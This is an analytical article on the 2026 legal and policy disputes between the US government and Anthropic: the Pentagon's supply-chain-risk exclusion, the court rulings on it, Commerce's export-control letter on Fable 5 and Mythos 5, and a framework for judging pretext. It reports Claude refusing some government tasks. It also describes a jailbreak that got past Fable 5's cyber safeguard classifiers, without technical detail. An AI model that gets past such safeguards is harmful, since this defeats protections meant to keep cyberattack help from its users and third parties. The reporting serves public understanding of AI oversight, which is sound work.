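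Katsas's majority opinion of 25 September gives more specific reasons. It begins with the limits that Anthropic builds into Claude. For example, the company has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and trains it to follow a written set of principles called a constitution. Such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. A dispute then arose over whether the contract allowed a use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work "as needed and intended". The D.C. Circuit majority considered this "ample support" for the exclusion.

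This argument is better than Michael's. It doesn't depend on Anthropic having live access to a deployed model or wanting to harm the United States, and Anthropic accepts the premise that it trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Its weakness is that other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Only the contract term clearly distinguished Anthropic from its competitors, since Hegseth said none of the others had raised such concerns.

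Katsas also rejected the company's constitutional claims. He wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a term it considered essential, not for supporting tighter regulation of AI. That distinction leaves out another part of the complaint, Anthropic's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. Lin's finding rested mainly on that criticism, which was harder to separate from the refusal than the company's general views on regulation.

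On due process, the majority found that the Pentagon had notified Anthropic promptly and given it a fair chance to object. By early June, Anthropic had also received a decision on its request for reconsideration. The court combined a second petition with the first and ruled on both.

The outcome depended most on the meaning of section 4713. Anthropic argued that the statute is aimed at hostile states and other bad actors, so a supply chain risk has to involve ill intent. The majority relied on the ordinary meanings of the words, under which "manipulate" can mean to control skilfully and "deny" can mean to refuse to allow. On that reading, the question is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

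### Henderson's dissent

At the hearing, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called the Pentagon's action a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*). Her written dissent is narrower. It deals only with the definition, which she concluded Anthropic does not meet. In her view, Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means".

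She reached that conclusion using the majority's rules for interpreting statutes, together with the law's legislative history. She objected most to how the majority's definition would affect ordinary contractors. Under it, she wrote, a contractor "poses not only a risk but a certainty of manipulating a covered article" once it is willing and able to enforce limits the Pentagon finds unreasonable.

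Suppose the invented ministry buys routers from a company whose licence forbids using them to tap journalists' phones, and the company builds the routers to block such tapping. The ministry signs the licence and later changes its mind. On the majority's reading, the company is a supply chain risk because it controls how the routers operate and denies the ministry a function, even though it disclosed everything before the sale. Henderson would say that an open condition of sale is the opposite of sabotage.

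The wording gives each side some support. The drafters put "maliciously" before only one of the listed acts, and extracting data can be harmful whatever the motive, which favours the majority. But "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that begins with sabotage, and a general phrase in that position usually covers similar acts. Congress also required a finding that the exclusion is necessary for national security, so the majority's reading would not let an agency exclude every vendor with an awkward licence. How much this protects vendors depends on how closely judges check the finding.

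Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic even if every official had been sincere, so her dissent does not support the claim of pretext. Lin is the only judge who accepted that claim.

### Where the courts differed

The two rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the judges were partly answering different questions.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| The law | Section 3252, which requires "an adversary" | Section 4713, which covers "any person" |
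| The measures | A ban across government, a ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, and exclusion from national security systems | Exclusion from the Pentagon's information systems and from contractors' work on them |
| Can an open refusal be a supply chain risk? | No | Yes |
| Claude's refusals of government tasks | A problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which Anthropic quickly helped to fix | A sign that Claude might refuse again |
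| The military operation | An executive asked a question, and Amodei confirmed there was no objection | The dispute left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work |
| The reason for acting | Public criticism | A refused contract term |
| Notice to the company | Too late, with no emergency to excuse it | Prompt, with a fair chance to object |
| Deference | Owed, but even the most generous version could not save the finding | "More deference" on assessments of national security |

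The first two rows don't contradict each other. A government can lawfully stop buying a product for its command systems and still break the law by forbidding every contractor to deal with the maker. If the D.C. Circuit had reviewed Hegseth's ban on contractors, it would have found no statute to support it, because his lawyers couldn't name one.

The judges' accounts of the same incidents are harder to reconcile. The CDC was using the ordinary commercial model, not Claude Gov, when Claude refused some of its prompts in 2025. Lin found no sign that anyone there suspected malice. The majority counted such refusals anyway, reasoning that malice made no difference to the user. Lin treated the question about the military operation as a single remark that came to nothing, while the majority treated it as a warning about the next operation. Both accounts can be accurate, because the incidents offer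 almost no evidence of sabotage but a little evidence that the product is undependable.

The same difference changes what the bargaining shows about motive. Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic only if it refused to sign, and Michael thought a deal was close the day after the designation. A signature would not reassure someone who feared sabotage, because a saboteur would sign too. Their willingness to settle is therefore good evidence against the reason Michael gave in his memo. It fits the majority's account of the Pentagon's motive better, because a new contract would remove much of the worry that a supplier might refuse lawful orders under its contract.

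That account still does not easily explain the rest of the record. A department that only wanted dependable software could have let the contracts lapse and accepted Amodei's help in switching to another supplier. It did not need to call the company a security risk or threaten the company's other customers. Under that account, Michael also had no reason to mention the press.

The government's motives were probably mixed and differed from one measure to the next. Anthropic probably would have lost its Pentagon work for refusing the term even if Amodei had never spoken to a reporter, since Hegseth had demanded the same term from every AI supplier. The ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic and the order to civilian agencies are much harder to explain without a wish to punish. The formal exclusion falls between these. To apply the fourth step of the retaliation test to the exclusion,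 a court would have to decide whether the Pentagon would have used a sabotage law against a company that refused quietly. Officials had never publicly used either law that way before.

When the record is thin and two motives are plausible, a judge who defers to the government by presuming good faith will accept the security reason. Lin did not presume good faith after reading the posts and the memo. A government could also win more often by using section 4713, which has a broader definition and sends every challenge to one court.

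### What is in force, and the appeals

Together the rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic's Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. Other agencies may use the model, and contractors may use it in the rest of their business. MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology, described much the same split in April, after the first provisional orders.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing en banc, by the D.C. Circuit's full bench instead of three judges. The company argues that the September ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Former security officials, including Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported the request, as did a group of Catholic theologians (Law360, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back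 Anthropic*).

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress had itself described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and courts rarely grant rehearing en banc. Anthropic's petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

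On 2 April the government appealed Lin's provisional order of 26 March to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. Both sides then agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled. The appeal covers only the provisional order, so the government would have to appeal the August judgment separately.

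## The June 2026 order that cut off access to two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners from using two new models, and the company ended up switching them off for Americans too. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over what the Pentagon and its suppliers would use, whereas this order restricted other people's access. An official who trusted Anthropic completely could still have wanted the order if he feared that hostile governments or criminals would use the models. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and many people saw the order as a continuation of that fight.

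### One model in two versions

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are versions of the same underlying model, which can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing weaknesses in important software before attackers can exploit them. It released Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block what look like requests for help with a cyberattack.

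The public version, Fable 5, depended on its safeguards for safety. A jailbreak is a way past those safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single kind of behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a wide range and would more or less turn Fable 5 into Mythos 5. Anthropic said at launch that it could not make any model immune to jailbreaks. It set the safeguards to block many harmless requests as well, so that a small failure would probably let through only harmless material.

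### How the letter worked

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, so it didn't have to make a public rule. The department has regularly sent such letters to stop American firms from supplying chips to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This letter covered almost everyone outside the United States and many people inside it. Anthropic needed an individual licence before sending either model abroad, moving it between or within foreign countries, or releasing it to a foreign person anywhere. The requirement would last until Commerce changed it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Commerce also threatened criminal and civil penalties in the letter.

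The restriction on people inside the country relied on the deemed export rule. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, because they could take the knowledge home. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but people on temporary work visas do.

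Suppose three people were using Fable 5 that afternoon: an American in Ohio, a doctor in London and a Canadian engineer at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. The letter did not restrict the American. The doctor's use required a licence because she was abroad, and the engineer's did because of the deemed export rule. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it could obey the letter only by cutting off everyone. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10.

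Lutnick's letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It cited two legal grounds. The first is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a foreign country's military intelligence will use an item. It applies to a short list of countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every nationality, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out. The second is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown thought the public record gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence,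 but knew of no precedent for requiring licences for every foreign person on that ground.

The letter was also narrower than its purpose, since it restricted only foreigners' access but was meant to shut off access for everyone. Lutnick had phoned Amodei to tell him it was coming. Amodei called back that night after realising that the company would have to take the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, an official told Axios for *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Export law covers foreign countries and foreign people, so Commerce could hardly have ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans at home, but restricting foreigners had the same effect.

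This means the letter can't be relied on as a full account of what officials wanted. It doesn't show that they were lying about the danger, since people who sincerely want a product withdrawn will also use whatever law is available.

### The day before the order

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got past some of Fable 5's safeguards while testing it. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the problem to White House officials and then to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

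Reports conflict on whether the government asked Amazon for its opinion. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy raised the problem during a call about something else. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that a person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Politico the company was responding to a request for feedback. Officials who had just issued an executive order on testing powerful models could be expected to ask a large cloud company about the newest one, although a sceptic could see such a request as a search for a reason to act.

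The two sides' accounts of 12 June come largely from unnamed people. The administration's main public account was a post by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, which Tom's Hardware summarised in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

| Point in dispute | Officials' account | Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the flaw? | It gave access to dangerous cyber abilities, and Sacks compared it to making a cyber weapon operable | It was narrow, and other companies' public models could produce the same results |
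| What did officials ask for? | A fix, or the withdrawal of the model | Withdrawal within 90 minutes, with no details of the threat |
| How did the company respond? | Amodei played the problem down and refused to fix it | It explained why it disagreed, and it never refused to fix anything |
| What had happened before the launch? | Officials had said that this release would be the first test of the new executive order | The company had announced the launch date to the government several times, and nobody had objected |

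Officials also complained that Amodei had been unavailable because he was at a wellness retreat, which an Anthropic spokesperson called "absolutely false". An official told Fox Business that the company's behaviour had destroyed trust (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

Both sides agree that Amodei argued the flaw was minor and left Fable 5 running. An official who had asked for a fix or a withdrawal would call that a refusal, while Amodei may have thought he was clearing up a mistake. If Anthropic's source is right that the company had 90 minutes, it could have complied only by withdrawing the model, because diagnosing the flaw, retraining the safeguards and testing them would probably take longer.

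The evidence made public since then mostly supports Anthropic's account of how serious the flaw was. The company reported that several less capable models could find the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 also showed how to exploit a weakness, and all eight of the other models Anthropic tried could do the same, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the order.

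But much of this evidence comes from Anthropic or from people who relied on it. Katie Moussouris, a security expert, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with Amazon's report, which she had received from Anthropic. On the other side, a White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt it had "proof".

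If Kimi could do the same thing, cutting foreigners off from Fable 5 removed very little danger, just as the hypothetical ministry gained little by replacing its routers with ones built from the same parts. Officials have a better argument, which is that larger flaws might exist. Amazon had found this one within two days of the launch, and Anthropic itself thought that somebody would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. The company had also said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards. An official who believed that might not want to wait for someone to find a larger flaw. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by every leading developer.

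### Reports of Chinese access to Mythos

Officials had also been worried about China since before Amazon's report. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the jailbreak and the order, and that it bars people in China from using its products.

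A second set of reports concerns a customer that Anthropic had admitted to Project Glasswing. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that the White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the order, after learning that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had received Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* reported that Wired had identified SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator, as a customer whose access officials had ordered Anthropic to revoke over alleged Chinese ties. SK Telecom said there was "no basis" for linking it with China. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecoms firm once the government asked.

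According to Washington Post reporting summarised by Herrera and Nolan, the administration had approved 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company. The Post reported that this damaged Anthropic's standing with the security agencies, and that the NSA was urging emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

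Nobody has published evidence of Chinese access, and the reports may describe one incident or two. If the reports are right, they help explain why a letter prompted by a jailbreak cited foreign military intelligence. They explain the cutoff of Mythos better than that of Fable, because the customer had received Mythos, the restricted model, directly and did not need to bypass the safeguards on Fable, the public one.

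### The easing and the withdrawal

Anthropic sent senior engineers to Washington that weekend to try to show that it had already solved the problem. Its co-founder Tom Brown helped lead the technical talks. A US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body for AI models, found the company's changes inadequate and asked for more.

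On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let more than 100 American companies and government agencies use Mythos 5, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The permission included their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place", and he reserved the right to change the requirement again. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the more dangerous version came back first. That is reasonable if the worry was about who had access, because Commerce knew the name of every organisation on the list.

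Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing his department's evaluation of the risk that they would fall into the wrong hands. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) said it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

Anthropic said it had trained another automated filter, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The filter also blocks more harmless programming work than before. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards had failed badly, though CAISI could have thought them strong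 in general and still wanted this gap closed.

The company also made four commitments:

- It will give the government early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release.
- It will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research.
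- It will work towards a voluntary security standard for all leading developers.

Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for judging jailbreaks. The scale would consider how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's findings, Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion. The two sides had no agreed scale on 12 June, which helps explain how one could see a routine flaw and the other an emergency.

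Most of the settlement's terms are remedies in the sense the ZTE and TikTok cases suggested, because they address the danger officials had cited. Nobody paid the Treasury, and no buyer friendly to the president acquired a stake. Early access gives officials more influence over launches, which they might also want for other reasons. But Anthropic had already let the government test its models for nearly two years, so part of the settlement continued an existing practice.

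### Is using a model from abroad an export?

When a doctor in London asks Fable 5 a question, only her question and the answer cross the border. Lawyers have considered three things that Commerce might have treated as the export.

| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees of Anthropic who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
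| Dangerous answers | Foreign users who obtain such answers | The letter restricts the models and doesn't mention particular answers |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | The rule on deemed exports requires a "release" of technology |

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) argues that export controls are best suited to model weights. But applying them to Anthropic's foreign staff could have kept away some of the researchers it needed to fix the flaw. The Commerce Department's second letter removed that problem.

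Rozenshtein also raised the idea that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using other controlled items, such as software for cyberattacks, so an answer that helped someone build such software might qualify. To justify a ban on all foreign use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers and that only a complete ban would. Harvard Law Review objected that the letter identified no controlled item that the models' answers would help produce.

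Under the broadest theory, merely using the model counts as a release. But Commerce explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release of it, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. Mayer Brown pointed to three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department took the same position on remote use of software. The opinions were still on the department's website when the letter went out.

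Commerce could answer that models are different because distillation lets a foreign laboratory extract some of what the company never released. Harvard Law Review compared distillation to reverse engineering object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can laboriously work back from object code to the source code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. The comparison weakens Commerce's case, but only if distillation is similarly laborious. Anthropic has itself repeatedly warned that Chinese laboratories copy its models this way.

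In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce control foreigners' remote access to American technology. Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both took this as a sign that the department lacks that power now, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power an agency may already have. The order also faces a constitutional objection, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground", but Rozenshtein thought its legal framework plausible on its face, unlike the one behind the Pentagon's designations.

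On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week later, before any court had ruled on the question.

The order's doubtful legal authority is poor evidence of a bad motive. The administration had opposed general rules for AI models and had stopped enforcing a Biden-era rule that controlled the export of their weights, so officials who suddenly became afraid of one model had no law designed for the purpose. Just Security similarly argued that, without broader regulation, Commerce might have only private, one-off orders to use.

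### Questions from Congress

House members Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June in a letter headed *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked for the facts behind the claimed risk of military-intelligence use and the evaluations Commerce had relied on. They also asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, when officials had first raised their concerns with Anthropic, and what the company had to do to get the order lifted.

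In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because is-informed letters don't require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments (S&P Global, 2026). He declined to confirm that Jassy had raised concerns. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said. "It was based on our evaluation of the risks." Pressed on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job.

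Kessler's answer about review covers only one of the letter's two legal grounds, the regulation on military intelligence. The four members had asked about the other, the provision on emerging technologies. They said it requires interagency work and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology to control. If they are right, the department skipped a required step, unless the military intelligence regulation was enough by itself to support the order.

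Other agencies were involved. The White House chief of staff, the national cyber director and Bessent discussed the model on the morning of the order, and a White House official says the NSA had looked at Amazon's findings. But as far as anyone has shown, the hurried process didn't produce a joint written assessment that outsiders could later compare with the officials' explanations.

### Punishment or fear

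Suspicion that the order was a punishment rests mainly on what came before it. In February, Trump had told the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products. Sacks, who defended the June order, had earlier accused the company of being "woke" and of stirring up fear to win favourable regulation. The day after the order, Hegseth boasted that his department had "kicked" Anthropic out, and wrote, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move." *How the Commerce crackdown on Anthropic could impact the Pentagon* (Breaking Defense, 2026) quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, as saying that the order "still smacks of an ongoing vendetta", even if Amazon's warning was genuine.

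Hegseth's post shows that he was pleased, but it is weak evidence of why Commerce acted, because no published account of the decision places him in the meetings or on the calls. The officials involved had also been getting on better with Anthropic that spring. Bullock said that the rest of the government had been "quietly walking back" the Pentagon's exclusion because Mythos was so useful. Bessent, the cabinet member Jassy warned, had helped bring the company back into talks with the White House, so he is unlikely to have been looking for an excuse. Sacks said that anyone linking the order to the Pentagon dispute was wrong.

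The NSA's earlier push for controls can support either reading. Some officials wanted controls before Amazon reported anything, just as Ross, in the census case, wanted his question before he had a reason for it. But Ross's staff had to search for a rationale unrelated to his interest in the question, whereas the NSA was already worried about foreigners getting access to this model. Amazon's report may have been more an opportunity to issue the order than the reason for it, but the report and the reason would both still concern security.

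Officials also gave differing reasons. On 12 June one told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps in a few weeks (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). A day later Sacks said the order could end as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw. A better filter on Fable 5 would not make the government's computers more secure. But several people were talking to reporters during a hectic weekend, and conflicting answers are common when a government has not settled its policy.

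The government's treatment of Anthropic's competitors is the best available test of whether the security reason was a pretext. Jassy had told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, but only Anthropic received a letter. An official said the next day that no other model had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model at that level would have to go through the government first.

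OpenAI soon provided a test of that claim. On 26 June the company said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and would first supply the model only to a small group of vetted partners whose names officials had seen (South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026)). OpenAI called this a "short-term step", but the model was still on hold in early July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit nine days before the announcement, so dislike of the company can't explain the request.

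Officials had stated a general rule early and then applied it to a company they liked, which counts against the theory that they restricted Anthropic out of spite but doesn't rule it out. By late June critics had spent two weeks asking why the government had singled out Anthropic, and a request to OpenAI gave officials a convenient answer. OpenAI also got its request before launch, whereas Anthropic, by its own account, had announced its launch date several times without hearing an objection, and then got an order with criminal penalties. Officials would reply that they asked Anthropic first and it said no. OpenAI agreed, so it is unclear how officials would have treated a favoured company that refused.

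The quick withdrawal is also more consistent with fear than with revenge. Officials who wanted to hurt Anthropic could have left the order in place, since courts have little room to review export controls. Instead, officials kept meeting the company's engineers and lifted the order after 18 days, once Anthropic had changed its safeguards. But they had other reasons to settle, because American security executives were protesting and European politicians were arguing that their countries should not depend on models the US government could switch off. And the order still did real damage to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

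Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, wrote that he couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness (Nolan, *A warning from Amazon*, 2026). Evidence since then makes hawkishness more likely, with some irritation at Anthropic affecting how harshly and quickly officials acted. They probably feared the model, though they may have overestimated what Amazon had found.

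A few dated documents could change that judgment. Kessler says an evaluation came first, but Jassy spoke to Bessent on a Thursday and Anthropic had the letter by Friday evening. If CAISI or the NSA documented the danger before the letter went out, the officials' account would be much stronger. If the tests came afterwards, the order would look more like the Pentagon's designation, where the reasons came after the decision.

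## How much each sign of pretext tells an outside observer

Critics of the June order pointed to the administration's earlier insults, and defenders of the order pointed to how quickly officials lifted it. Both facts are consistent, to some degree, with either a sincere or a pretextual motive. To judge how strongly such a fact indicates either motive, an observer has to ask how often it would occur if the officials were sincere.

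An official's behaviour is evidence of pretext only if dishonest officials are more likely to behave that way than honest ones. People who suspect a pretext tend to ask only whether a dishonest official would do the same, and the answer is nearly always yes. For example, a dishonest minister might well ban a company the month after it criticised him, but an honest minister might too if the criticism was part of a dispute that also revealed a real danger.

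### A worked example

A sign's likelihood ratio is the share of pretextual bans that show it divided by the share of sincere bans that show it. If a sign appears in 60 per cent of pretextual bans and 20 per cent of sincere ones, the ratio is 3, and seeing the sign triples the odds of pretext. A sign with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, even if it looks bad.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has imposed 1,000 vendor bans and that 200 of them were pretextual. The prior, meaning the probability of pretext before anyone looks at a particular ban, is then 20 per cent. The country's minister now bans a router maker that criticised him the month before and that he has insulted in public. Criticism comes shortly before 60 per cent of pretextual bans and 20 per cent of sincere ones, so its likelihood ratio is 3. Ministers insult the vendor in 60 per cent of pretextual bans and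 15 per cent of sincere ones, so the likelihood ratio for insults is 4.

| Bans that fit the description | Pretextual | Sincere | Chance of pretext |
|---|---|---|---|
| All bans | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Recent criticism | 120 | 160 | 43% |
| Recent criticism and insults, if the two are unrelated | 72 | 24 | 75% |
| Recent criticism and insults, if one leads to the other | 90 | 80 | 53% |

The 75 per cent figure treats the two signs as independent, so it multiplies the starting odds of 1 to 4 by both ratios, 3 and 4, to get 3 to 1. But criticism makes ministers angry, and angry ministers insult people even when their engineers have found a real danger. The last row assumes that once a company has criticised the minister, insults follow in 75 per cent of pretextual bans and 50 per cent of sincere ones. This lowers the ratio for insults to 1.5 and the chance of pretext to 53 per cent, so an observer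 who treated the signs as independent would be far too confident that the ban was pretextual.

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the Anthropic case, Judge Lin similarly combined several signs of pretext, relying on "an accumulation of unusual circumstances", a phrase from the Supreme Court. The two posts, the ban on contractors and the rushed paperwork all came out of one Friday afternoon and the days that followed. Michael's email saying that a contract was close adds more evidence than another of these related events would, since anger would not explain it.

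A critic who looks for many signs will also find some in most bans, including sincere ones. If eight independent signs each appear in a fifth of sincere bans, 83 per cent of sincere bans will show at least one. Justice Thomas gave a similar warning in the census case.

The prior probability of pretext matters as much as the signs. If only 5 per cent of bans are pretextual, the related signs in the example raise the chance to 19 per cent. If half are, they raise it to 82 per cent. Judges who presume good faith effectively start with a low prior, so they can agree with a company's lawyers on every fact and still reach the opposite conclusion. The motive behind most bans never comes out, so nobody knows the true prior or can measure the real ratios, and the weights below are judgements.

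### Contradictory conduct

Officials who believe a vendor is dangerous usually stop relying on it, so conduct that contradicts the stated reason can be the strongest sign of pretext, depending on when it happened. In June 2025 the government cleared Claude for its most sensitive unclassified cloud work, and in August it agreed to offer Claude Gov to all three branches, but both decisions, like the Top Secret clearance, came before the dispute.

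Michael's email is much better evidence of pretext because he sent it after writing his memo. Keeping Claude for up to six months during the changeover is poor evidence, since a ministry that sincerely considered its routers a threat would also need time to replace them.

Courting a vendor while banning it suggests pretext most strongly when the same official does both. If the trade ministry courts the vendor while the defence ministry bans it, the two ministries may simply disagree.

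### Timing and insults

When a ban closely follows a company's criticism, the timing alone is weak evidence of pretext. Officials often notice a danger because of a dispute. A company that hears a ban is coming also has good reason to complain publicly before it arrives, in which case the ban was planned before the criticism.

If the government tolerated a company's earlier criticism, that can be evidence that a later ban was not retaliation for it. The D.C. Circuit majority used this reasoning against Anthropic, in a passage that appears in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but the Pentagon still gave it a contract, and officials kept negotiating after Amodei published his essay in January. They acted only when the talks broke down, so the majority saw "no causal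 connection" between the company's advocacy and the exclusion.

Lin used the same contract to argue that the limits on Claude had not worried the Pentagon either. Both arguments have the same weakness, because Anthropic's advocacy and its limits had both existed for years. The new developments were the Pentagon's demand for different terms, which dated from the autumn, and the newspaper coverage of the dispute, which began in January. They came too close together for timing to show which one prompted the Pentagon to act.

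The refusal and the criticism are also hard to separate in principle. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) called the company's stance principled, even noble, but argued that "the refusal itself is not speech". It added the caveat that a company can object on free speech grounds to producing custom expression, and that a model like Claude is arguably built out of expression.

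Hostile statements are weak evidence of pretext too, because officials also insult vendors they sincerely fear. The majority thought such rhetoric "seldom provides a sound basis" for judging whether the government acted lawfully, and noted that Hegseth's post also complained about the refused contract term. An insult about the company's opinions is stronger evidence, because an official who fears sabotage has no need to criticize those opinions. It is stronger still when it appears in the document that justifies the ban, as it did in Michael's memo.

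Lin thought that announcing the punishment on social media before the formal process began made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic. That argument is persuasive only if these officials don't announce sincere decisions the same way, and this administration announces a great deal on social media.

### Breadth and the treatment of similar vendors

A ban that is broader than the danger justifies is only moderate evidence of pretext. How officials respond when someone points out the problem is better evidence. The FCC soon narrowed its entry on power inverters, whereas the Pentagon's lawyers resisted an order blocking a contractor ban even though they didn't defend the ban itself.

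Sparing similar vendors is also only moderate evidence of pretext, because officials may not have looked at them yet. The best comparison is with a vendor that poses the same danger but has not quarrelled with the government. Lin observed that many defence technology suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update, yet the Pentagon had not called them saboteurs. But the majority thought the danger lay in the refused term, and no other AI supplier is known to have refused it quietly, so the comparison can't show whether the refusal or the publicity caused the exclusion.

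### Procedure and changing reasons

Skipped steps are weak evidence of pretext, since officials also skip them in emergencies and through carelessness. Using a power for the first time is weak evidence too, because officials facing a new technology will often have to use powers in new ways. For example, an export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never before used the emerging-technology power it cited in the June letter.

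Some procedural failures are stronger signs of pretext than others. A late notice to Congress may be only an oversight. But considering milder measures, as the Pentagon was required to do, would have tested its reason, so skipping that step suggests that officials didn't want the reason tested or didn't care whether it was sound.

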